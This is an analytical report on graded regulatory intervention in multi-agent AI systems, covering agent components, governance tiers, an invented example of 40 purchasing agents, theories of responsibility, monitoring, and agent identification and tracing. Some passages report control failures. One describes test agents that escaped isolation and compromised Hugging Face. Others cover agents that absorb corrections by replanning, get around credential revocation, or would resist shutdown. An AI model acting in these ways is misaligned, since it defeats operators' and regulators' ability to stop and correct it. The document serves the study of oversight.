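# Graded regulatory intervention in systems of many AI agents

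## What a distributed autonomous system is, and what it means to intervene in one

A distributed autonomous system is a set of AI agents and supporting components that act together. No single agent, and often no single firm, determines what they jointly do. Graded regulatory intervention means slowing, restricting, suspending or stopping such a system while it runs, to a degree that fits the danger. Such powers are old. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces them across escalator emergency buttons, process plants, railways and the grounding of aircraft. The US Congress, for example, required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893. AI agents do not fit easily into this tradition, because one activity, such as buying stock for a shop, may run through models, programs and servers that belong to different companies.

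### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a model joined to a program that lets it use tools and take actions over several steps with limited supervision. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, an agent differs from an ordinary prompt because it runs in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. If one approach fails, the agent can try another without further input from a person.

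The model cannot do any of this alone. Perez points out that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the email account. That program is called the agent program. Reid and colleagues divide it into a harness, which runs the loop and translates between the model's text and real actions, and a scaffold, which connects the model to particular tools, memory and services. In a working product, several pieces of software usually share these functions.

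| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns instructions and earlier results into a plan or a request to act | The company that trained it |
| Agent program | Runs the loop, carries out requests, applies limits and approval steps | The business using the agent, or a supplier it pays |
| Tools | Do particular jobs, such as searching, paying or querying a database | Whoever offers the tool, often an outside firm |
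| Credentials | Open accounts and services to the agent program (passwords, digital keys) | The account holder and the service that issued them |
| Servers | Run the agent program, and often the model | Usually a cloud company |

Because an agent program is conventional software, someone with the right access can halt the agent by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This works whatever text the model then produces. Perez adds the condition that the agent must not be able to alter, disable or get around the control. Cancelling a credential does little, for example, if the agent can obtain another.

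The right-hand column of the table draws mainly on *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, in which Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) write that an agent's components are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party". They give the example of a company that checks its financial records with two cooperating agents. One agent summarises sensitive employee data, using the company's own control logic and a model from an outside provider. The other looks up supporting records, using a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. The company owns both agents, but they run in a cloud, and it hosts neither the servers nor the underlying model. Bodea and colleagues use the example to motivate a security system they designed, so it illustrates how agents can be composed but doesn't measure how many are composed this way.

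### Developers, deployers and infrastructure operators

Three roles appear throughout this report. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts the agent to use, and the infrastructure operator runs the underlying servers, networks or gateways.

The European Union's AI Act divides the parties involved a little differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on those models, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. The second category has grown with the market for agents. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers that sell agents as a service, through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents, often with the supplier's engineers working inside the customer's organisation to fit the agent to its systems. A shop can therefore deploy an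 agent without employing anyone who could build one, or perhaps anyone who could quickly dismantle it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds intermediaries that sell narrower services, such as fine-tuning or monitoring a model.

A tool such as a payment service or a product database may determine what an agent can do. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the tool's maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the EU AI Act, which leaves its relationships with other parties mostly to contract.

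One firm may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. A cloud company may also train models and distribute applications. A role therefore describes what a party can do in a given system. The same firm may be able to reconfigure an agent completely in one system but only switch off the machine it runs on in another.

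Knowledge is divided in the same way. The developer knows most about how the model tends to fail, while the user knows what the work is for and what the consequences of a failure would be. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain. Better disclosure would narrow this gap but not close it because, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular environment.

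### Four kinds of distribution

"Distributed" can describe either how a single agent is made up or how multiple agents relate to each other. The number of people who would have to cooperate to halt the system differs between the two cases.

The simplest arrangement is a single agent whose components belong to several firms. A company rents a model, runs its agent program on a rented server and connects a few outside tools. Reid and colleagues treat a company and its AI vendor in this position as jointly deploying a single agent. The parties have contracts with one another, and the deployer is the obvious first contact for a regulator.

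In a second arrangement, many agents have one owner. The agents affect one another through links, which may be messages, calls between programs, or files they all read and write. An owner can run the same specification as many separate instances, each with its own context. Coding assistants already do something like this when one agent hands parts of a job to several workers in parallel. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance, the first of their three tiers of agent systems. One organisation has authority over every agent and can impose whatever controls it likes.

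An operator can have authority over every agent in a system and still not know what the system is doing. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 of its own agents in an internal test of their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents built a message board to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face's staff shut the attack down without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not establish that the agents were its own until four days later.

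When agents belong to several owners, each owner can command only its own. The second Australian tier, federated governance, covers cases where the owners have accepted a common framework. Reid and colleagues give this framework two layers. The first is an agreement that states what the participants commit to, including who pays when something goes wrong. The second is a shared technical layer of message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The participants may write the rules themselves, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. The participants' interests may diverge. In a marketplace that Amazon governs, for example, large retailers run pricing systems from vendors such as Revionics that change prices many times a day in response to competitors. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within fixed limits, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

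Finally, agents may operate on networks where nobody can identify an owner. The nearest Australian tier is the open environment, in which agents meet unknown counterparties and no central body governs them all. That tier is defined by the absence of common rules, so every agent in it might still have a traceable owner. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in each interaction, and they leave to legal scholars the agent that has outlived or become separated from the person on whose authority it acted. A network without identifiable owners is therefore an extreme case of an open environment and needs separate treatment.

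A system's tier depends on the weakest common governance between any two of its agents, and that can change without the owner changing anything. A customer-service agent built for human callers is under singular governance until a customer sends an agent to make the call. The system then includes an agent that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn of this, but they also say elsewhere that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

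In mid-2026, the same authors consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. Most of the agents they heard about either helped staff with work that a person could check or handled narrow customer tasks under strict limits. Deliberate coordination among agents was rare outside coding. The authors had only a modest number of conversations, and the market is changing fast, but the evidence suggests that much of the discussion of systems with several owners concerns arrangements that are only beginning to appear.

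### A running example

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. Several retailers own 40 purchasing agents between them. Some use a model from one provider, and the rest use a model from another. All 40 run on one cloud company's servers. Each agent may place orders below $5,000 without approval and places up to six an hour.

Under these limits, one agent can commit its owner to just under $30,000 in an hour. But at full speed the 40 agents together can place 240 orders an hour, worth just under $1.2 million in total, without anyone having to approve them.

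The retailers are the deployers. Each holds the purchasing accounts of its own agents and can change their limits, but has no access to a competitor's. The two model providers are the developers; either could withdraw its model, which would disable agents belonging to more than one retailer. The cloud company is the infrastructure operator and could switch off all 40. Each supplier sees only the orders addressed to it. The regulator's powers depend on the law, and it has no direct connection to any of the machines.

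The example belongs to the kind with many agents and several owners. It would also count as federated governance if the retailers had accepted common rules, but at the outset they have not. Each has a contract with the cloud company, and those contracts create no duties between retailers.

### What counts as intervention

To intervene is to change what a system can do while it is running. If a retailer caps its agents' orders at $5,000 before the agents go into service, it has made a rule in advance. If it lowers the cap to $500 one afternoon because orders have suddenly tripled, it has intervened. If a supplier later sues over cancelled orders, the question is one of liability. The three cases differ in when somebody acts and whether the action reaches the system in time to change what it does.

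Much AI regulation applies before release. The EU AI Act classifies systems by intended use and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check modelled on European product-safety law. The duties for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this approach suits agents badly, because an agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions people give it afterwards, while most reporting to authorities takes place before the product reaches the market. The Act also gives authorities powers to intervene. They can require a provider to withdraw, recall or restrict a system, and in some circumstances can ask third parties to restrict the interfaces through which people reach it. However, these powers were designed for products rather than for a stream of transactions.

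Liability works through the prospect of having to pay, which may lead a retailer to set careful limits, but a judgment a year later cannot recall an order. Liability also cannot discipline the agent, which has no money or job to lose, so the consequences must fall on a person or a firm.

An episode from June 2026, which Perez recounts, shows how hard it can be to grade an intervention, because an order aimed at one class of users ended up cutting off all of them. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that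 had prompted the order.

Grading an intervention therefore means judging both its strength and its scope. Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that a machine is simply on or off. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or access to tools. In the running example, a soft stop might halve the order rate of one agent, or of every agent using one provider's model. A hard stop might cancel the credentials of one agent or all 40. Someone could impose these measures at points ranging from the model down to the power supply.

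Proposals for intervening well repeatedly include three tools. Monitoring means collecting enough information about agents and their interactions to notice a danger and identify whose agents are involved. Staged intervention is a sequence of increasingly strong measures, each with its own condition for moving up or back down. A shutdown right is a legally recognised power to order or carry out a halt. Under Perez's scheme, lawmakers defining such a right must settle what can be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

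## Why graded intervention is hard when many agents act

Monitoring, staged intervention and shutdown rights are all meant to help someone fit a measure to a danger while a system runs. We can write an intervention as a pair (s, A), where A is the set of agents it applies to and s is its strength, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete halt). An intervention is graded if s can take values between 0 and 1, A can be smaller than the whole system, and whoever imposes the measure chooses both on current evidence and revises them when the evidence changes. For example, a retailer that halves the order rate of three agents for an afternoon has made a graded intervention with s = 0.5 and three agents in A.

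An on/off switch allows only s = 0 and s = 1, usually for everything at once. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, criticises treating human control this way, as something a system either has or lacks. Sahoo proposes a score that falls as control weakens, with restrictions that tighten as the score falls. At a middle level, for example, agents may take only reversible actions. The proposal is a design, which Sahoo illustrates with an invented drone mission.

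Unlike a graded intervention, a risk class such as those in the EU AI Act is fixed before the system runs. An agent becomes more dangerous when it gains access to a bank account, but its class need not change. For general-purpose models, the Act uses training compute as a rough measure of capability, and training compute does not change with the agent's permissions either. The initial classification can also be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. California and New York instead attach their heavier duties to large developers, which avoids some of the difficulty of classification but may miss capable agents that smaller firms build or deploy.

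Punishment comes after the harm, and it is also hard to apply to AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds that the usual means of disciplining a human agent, such as pay, supervision, penalties and dismissal, transfer badly to AI. Giving an AI agent something to lose, so that it responds to penalties, would create new problems. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and penalties do little to cure incompetence.

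The pair (s, A) also shows four conditions that a graded intervention seems to need. First, someone must be able to identify and reach each agent in A. Second, someone must know how much of the harm is due to each agent in order to choose the right s for it. Third, the effect must stay within A and be roughly what was intended, or the choice is of no use. Fourth, the party that sees the danger, the party entitled to act and the party able to act must be the same, or must be in touch quickly enough to matter. Distribution arguably makes graded intervention hard because it makes all four conditions harder to meet at once, even where stopping everything would be easy. This argument depends on whether each condition is really necessary.

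### Forty small orders

Suppose the 40 purchasing agents from the running example all buy the same product, and suppliers have $200,000 worth of it for the week. In ten minutes, each agent places one order for $4,800. Every order is below the $5,000 limit, and one order in ten minutes is exactly the permitted rate of six an hour. Each agent takes 2.4% of the week's supply, but together they take 40 × $4,800 = $192,000, or 96%, which leaves $8,000 worth for anyone who buys the product by hand.

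No agent has broken its limit, so there is no rule-breaker to restrain. Removing any one agent would not have helped much either, since the other 39 orders would still have taken $187,200. Suppose serious harm begins once the agents take more than half the supply. Twenty orders, totaling $96,000, stay within that threshold, and 21, totaling $100,800, exceed it. An authority would therefore have had to prevent 20 of the 40 orders, and it could not have told from the orders alone which 20 to prevent.

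Sahoo describes a similar pattern within a single agent, whose minor actions are each authorised but together add up to something irreversible. The owner of a single agent can keep a running total of its actions, but when there are several owners, there may be nobody keeping one.

Forty identical orders in ten minutes is a contrived case, because the agents would have to react to the same signal, such as a news report of a shortage, at about the same time. This is more plausible if many of them run on the same model.

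### Finding something to address

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls the first condition addressability. Something is addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. People have bodies, names and identity documents, and companies have registered offices. A running agent may have nothing comparable. It may be one of many instances and may disappear when its task is done. An agent may also create subagents to help it. Kolt cites a warning by Alan Chan and colleagues that stopping the harm may then mean intervening on the subagents as well. The set A can therefore change while an authority is still drawing it up.

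The authority could direct its orders to the agents' owners instead of the agents. This would solve much of the problem in the running example, because the retailers are identifiable firms and an order to one of them can cover every subagent its agents create. The main drawback is that it is slower. Each retailer has to receive, understand and carry out the order, and to slow all 40 agents the authority would have had to reach every retailer within a few minutes.

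Regulators cannot hold an agent's owner responsible if nobody can find one. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. For such cases, they draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and, if the owners do not appear, sell it to pay a claim. This law developed because shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

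The analogy seems to fit the funds better than the software. Arresting a ship stops it because a ship is one object in one place, but copies of an agent may run on many machines, and seizing one copy stops only that copy.

A regulator needs a target for an intervention, but it can target an owner, an account or a server instead of an individual agent. This choice affects how many agents the measure reaches. An order to a retailer may affect all of that retailer's agents when only one is causing trouble, and an order to the cloud company may affect all 40 agents.

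### Dividing the harm into shares

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can seem that nobody is responsible for the whole. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about it in relation to computers in 1996. Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to AI agents, where different firms hold the responsibility, the control and the knowledge. This can complicate incident reporting under the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report a serious incident where they can establish a causal link to their system or model. That link may be hard to establish when the outcome depended on a model, several outside tools and the deployer's settings.

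A responsibility gap is a different problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Matthias, who argued that nobody can predict a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of gap, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Königs has questioned whether such gaps are a real problem. The $192,000 case is mainly a problem of many hands. Each retailer could foresee that its own agents might place such orders, because it had allowed them to, but not what its competitors' agents would do in the same ten minutes.

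#### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, beyond a certain degree of autonomy, no one can divide responsibility properly at all. They model what they call a human-agent collective, which is a set of people and AI agents with an arrow from one participant to another wherever the first one's output influences the second. They then define two kinds of autonomy for an AI agent:

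- Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve.
- Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the information in the agent's beliefs that it does not share with its supervisor.

The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy. The theorem concerns loops of arrows that pass through at least one human and at least one AI agent. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and n is the number of participants in the smallest such loop.

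Responsibility for each type of outcome takes the form of a set of shares, one for each participant. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of these shares:

- Attributability: a participant with a positive share must have had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability: no share may exceed the probability that the participant could have assigned to the outcome, given what it did and knew.
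- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also relies on three assumptions about the collective. First, each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and an autonomous part, weighted by the agent's executive autonomy. Second, a participant has some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when it has some ability to affect it. Third, feedback around every loop dies down, and the collective settles into a single equilibrium. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, no set of shares meets all four requirements if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

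In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that every loop gives rise to some type of outcome that only its members can affect. By attributability, only those n members can then have a share of the responsibility. Next, they argue that to predict the outcome, a member has to predict at least one AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, which limits the member's foresight, and therefore its share, to 1 − Λ. The n shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

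Better auditing helps in this model only if it makes the agents more predictable and so lowers Λ. Those in charge would have to reduce the agents' autonomy, assign shares of responsibility without regard to causation or foresight, or leave some responsibility unassigned.

The proof's limit of 1 − Λ does not seem to follow, because someone with no information about the other participants can still predict a common outcome. If the outcome happens 90% of the time, their foresight is about 0.9, however autonomous the agents are. The paper's appendix includes this base rate in a related formula, but the limit that the theorem relies on omits it. The proof's first step is also doubtful, because a participant outside the loop whose output feeds into it would normally affect where the loop settles.

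The limit is more plausible for rare outcomes, but there the paper's foreseeability requirement conflicts with its requirement that shares add up to 1, even without any AI. Suppose a person working alone takes a one-in-ten risk of starting a fire, and a fire starts. Their share can be at most 0.1, so the shares cannot add up to 1. A court could still hold that person fully liable. The conflict has little to do with how many agents took part.

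It is also unclear whether the model's assumptions hold for real deployments. The model excludes feedback that grows instead of dying down, although an authority might most want to intervene in a runaway loop. It also keeps the arrows between agents fixed during the analysis, while real agents may create subagents or meet new counterparties. Tibebu and Shemtaga leave measuring autonomy in working products to future research. They chose the numbers in their examples, which put a hospital system at 0.175 and a trading system at 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667. Their simulations of 3,000 random collectives matched the theorem, but they say this tests the model's internal consistency and not its fit to deployed systems.

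The theorem does not cover the 40 purchasing agents, which act in parallel with no human in the loop during those ten minutes.

#### Intervening without shares

Even a sound theorem of this kind would be about who should answer for a harm, and an authority can often stop a harm without settling that. Courts can also avoid dividing responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, and Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this as a precedent for shared responsibility. They also draw on a legal test under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. All 40 orders pass this test. Any 21 of them would take more than half the supply and no 20 would, so each order is a necessary member of some set of 21. But a judgment comes long after the stock has gone, and a test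 that all 40 orders pass does not help an authority choose which 20 to prevent.

A limit on the total is more useful for a system that is still running. In Sahoo's drone mission, eight drones each have a budget of 5 for irreversible actions, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group budget would run out before every drone had used its full budget, and no one would have to decide which drone was at fault. A limit of $100,000 on the purchasing agents would allow 20 orders and block the 21st.

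This suggests that an intervention can be effective without assigning each agent a share of the responsibility. Attribution still matters for fairness, because a limit on total orders penalises whoever orders late, which may be a shop with empty shelves rather than one that is hoarding. Someone must also track the total and enforce the limit. Sahoo's drones have a single commander who could do this, but the retailers have no equivalent.

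### Keeping effects local and predictable

Restraining some agents is a modest and proportionate measure only if the others carry on as before and cannot make up the difference. Suppose 20 of the 40 agents use one provider's model, and an authority halts them. In the next ten minutes, the other 20 buy $96,000 worth of the product, just under half the supply. Unless something else stops them, they can buy the same amount in the ten minutes after that, so the halt would only double the time it takes for 96% of the supply to be bought.

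The agents under restraint may adapt too. Sahoo calls it correction absorption when an agent accepts a correction and then replans so that its behaviour hardly changes. Sahoo proposes measuring this by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. Suppose a retailer halves the maximum value of each order its agent can place, intending to halve the agent's spending. If the agent had been ordering at half its permitted rate, it could order twice as often and spend as much as before, so the ratio would be 0.

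Sahoo also describes how the effect of one compromised agent might spread, but does not report an observed case. The agent behaves oddly, and its neighbours respond defensively and become harder to correct. Those neighbours then look odd to their own neighbours, who respond in the same way.

Gardhouse and colleagues have a related doubt about two traditional emergency tools, kill switches and rollbacks. They consider it naive to assume that halting agents or reversing their actions is technically feasible. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify the events in advance, and agents often act in situations nobody anticipated. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible. The EU AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to supply a stop button, or a similar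 procedure, that halts the system in a safe state.

The argument is strong against rollbacks. A retailer can cancel an order, but that does not help a buyer who has already gone without. The argument is weaker against kill switches because it applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can press a button in response to something nobody foresaw, if they notice it in time. Halting the system may also prevent further harm, even if it cannot undo harm already done.

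Perhaps an authority does not need to predict individual agents at all. Traffic engineers do not know where each driver is going, but they can time the lights on a main road from average flows. Averages are easier to predict than individuals because individual deviations partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how independent the individuals are. If the orders of N agents each vary with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

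σ × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N).

For 40 independent agents, the standard deviation of their average is about 0.16σ, where σ is the standard deviation for a single agent. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.72σ, which makes the average of the 40 agents about as hard to predict as the average of two independent ones.

The actions of agents that share a model and read the same news are likely to be correlated. The correlation may rise during an emergency, since a public restriction gives every agent the same new information at the same moment. Statistical control therefore looks reasonable for varied agents in ordinary conditions, but an authority could rely on it less in a case like the 40 orders. Predictable effects may be the hardest of the four conditions to do without.

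### Linking those who see, those entitled to act and those able to act

In the purchasing example, no party both sees the whole danger and can act on it. A supplier whose stock is running out does not know whether other suppliers have any left. The cloud company could stop every agent, but it would normally have no reason to look at what they are buying. A regulator entitled to order a halt would have to go through one of the firms. The same problem arose in the Hugging Face attack, where the company that saw the harm did not know whose agents were causing it.

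EU law divides responsibility further. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national market surveillance authorities generally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office is also responsible for a system when one firm made both the system and its underlying model, but it needs national authorities to carry out coercive measures on their territory. National authorities must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, whereas the Commission has discretion over whether to respond to one involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

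The Act divides the companies' duties in a similar way. A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and must either build in the oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put the provider's measures into practice, although the deployer is closest to what the system does. A shop's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case these duties would not apply to it.

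Kolt argues that it is hard for a person to oversee the whole system, because monitoring is costly when agents act at superhuman speed and scale. He also cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who note the circularity of asking people to check a system that was supposed to improve on their performance. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only identifies problems, and acting on them may disrupt important work that the agents are doing.

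Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already submit under the Act, perhaps in the AI Office. This might help regulators understand which kinds of agents are in use. It would not have helped with the 40 orders, because most of that information predates a product's release and companies can update it in periodic reports.

The regulator could avoid much of the delay by authorising the cloud company in advance to halt the agents as soon as they had bought half of the week's supply, without waiting for a call or a hearing. This seems the most promising reply to the argument. It also avoids part of the problem with automatic kill switches, because a threshold on quantity does not require anyone to foresee why the agents would all buy at once. Someone would still have to foresee which quantity matters, since a threshold on the share of supply would miss a case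 where the agents drove up the price while buying very little.

To get the information it needs, the cloud company would also have to rely on suppliers to report orders as they arrived, and somebody would have to decide which products and suppliers count as one market. In Perez's scheme, lawmakers decide separately who may stop a system and whose knowledge counts. Delegation alone addresses only who may stop a system.

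Even with good information, the cloud company has only crude ways to intervene. It can switch off the agents' machines, but it may have no way to refuse the 21st order while letting an agent finish paying for an earlier one. It may also hesitate to act, because the retailers are its customers and might all claim compensation if the alarm was false. A regulator that delegated its authority would therefore have to decide beforehand who pays for a mistaken halt.

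## Monitoring: identifying agents and detecting harm that none causes alone

A cloud company with advance authority to halt the 40 purchasing agents can use that authority well only if it knows what they are buying and how much is left. Monitoring is meant to supply that information, but people use the word for four activities, each of which makes a different kind of intervention possible. An inventory lists which agents exist. Attribution ties an agent to a person or firm that can answer for it. Recording preserves what the agent did. Pattern detection looks across many agents for something that none of them shows alone.

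| Activity | In the purchasing example | Intervention it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of the 40 running agents and the model each one uses | A measure that covers all agents, or all agents on one model, and spares human buyers |
| Attribution | The retailer behind each agent | A warning, limit or suspension for one owner's agents |
| Recording | The time, price and product of each order | Tightening or relaxing a measure already in force, and investigating afterwards |
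| Pattern detection | A running total of orders for the scarce product | A limit on the total before serious harm begins |

Doing one of these well does not make up for failing at the others. Even perfect records of one supplier's orders, for example, do not give the total across suppliers.

### Giving each agent an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent, because existing labels are too coarse. A user account covers everything that one person runs, and an API token, a digital key for using a particular service, doesn't identify anyone at other services. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them, so an authority may want to stop one and leave the other alone.

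The ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. In the basic version, the company that hosts the AI system generates the identifier when a user starts a new session. The first half identifies the system and the second half identifies the instance. The attributes include a system card (a document on how the system was tested and how it tends to fail), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created. The hosting company sends the ID with each request to an outside service.

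Chan and colleagues consider an agent that recommends films and purchases but malfunctions, spamming forums and overloading websites. Each website notes the agent's ID, blocks the agent and reports it to the hosting company. After receiving several reports about the same ID, the company investigates, tells the user and may shut the agent down. Without an ID, a website could cancel the agent's token or block its internet address, but the agent could move on to another site and nobody would connect the complaints. The scheme fails if the hosting company ignores the reports.

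Links between IDs are meant to make subagents traceable. If an agent making scam calls creates subagents at several hosting companies, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But a user can break the chain by copying instructions into a new session by hand.

An ID is useful only if others can trust it. Encrypted connections guard against someone altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures guard against someone inventing one and claiming that a trusted company issued it. To guard against someone attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer can use cryptography to bind the ID to the agent's particular outputs. These measures don't ensure that the attributes listed in an ID are accurate. For example, Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

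*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell agents apart within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A retailer can manage its own agents with local identifiers, but a supplier that takes orders from several retailers needs global ones.

### Finding the owner

An agent's identifier does not have to name the person or company behind it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for verifying who a person or company is and then tying that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only a registry can connect to a driver. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the owners' names and release them when there is a legal reason.

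Certificates could add claims about which tools an agent can use or how closely people review its work. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a discouraging precedent. It sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking their policies, and research published in 2009 found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace agents that carry no ID but use a model hosted by a vendor. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places a distinctive string, such as an odd reference number, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. Because the agent passes what it reads to the model, the string should appear in the vendor's logs. The vendor searches a narrow window around that time to find the session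 and identify the account. It can then warn the owner or restrict the agent.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the owner is not trying to hide. An owner who is could rewrite incoming text to remove strange strings, so the researchers use combinations of topic, tone or page layout that the agent needs for its task. Removing these signals also damages the agent's performance. The method does not cover agents that run entirely on their owner's hardware. It also requires a report, a planted signal and a search, so it is better suited to suspending an account than to blocking the 21st order in a ten-minute rush.

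### Logs, live monitoring and separate channels

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats logging and real-time monitoring as separate measures. A log stores an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Both the company hosting the agent and the outside service it uses can keep one. The host's log helps explain why the agent acted as it did, while the service's log helps show what the agent did to the service. Kolt points out that AI agents have an advantage over human employees here, because developers can design them to record their work in detail automatically.

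Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens and may block it, without necessarily storing anything. Avoiding storage matters to businesses that worry about confidentiality. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud providers already offered to keep no logs for certain customers, subject to live checks for abuse. Google's version of this offer kept logs for 72 hours. Such offers conflict with the tracing method of Chocron and colleagues, which works only while the vendor still has the log.

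Because live monitoring requires immediate decisions, it works best with clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. Chan and colleagues also suggest combining information about many agents and flagging cases where a measure of their joint activity passes a threshold. To detect price-fixing, for example, a monitor might measure how closely the agents' prices move together. As a precedent, Chan and colleagues cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. It collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can total each trader's activity across accounts and brokers. No equivalent system covers the suppliers in the purchasing example.

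Chan and colleagues would also separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. A service could give agents their own software interface, or agents could have their own block of internet addresses. During an incident, the service could then close the agents' channel and keep the human one open, so a supplier could halt every agent's orders while a shopkeeper went on buying by hand. To attract agents to their channel, the service could make it faster or allow more requests through it. This incentive weakens as agents get better at using websites designed for people, so Chan and colleagues thought in early 2025 that the time to establish such channels might be limited.

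### What companies have built and disclosed

Websites can already identify some agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its web requests so that websites could check their origin. Seven of the 30 had published stable labels and internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, usually from a home or local address. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

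Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Twelve agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when they reached a rate limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, although on some business platforms users could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so a company may have safeguards it has not documented. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

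Some agents do not identify themselves because companies disagree over whether they should have to. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant and should not face the restrictions that websites place on automated crawlers. This argument has some force when one assistant runs an errand for one person, but less when thousands arrive at once, because a service that cannot tell them from people cannot slow them down without slowing people down too.

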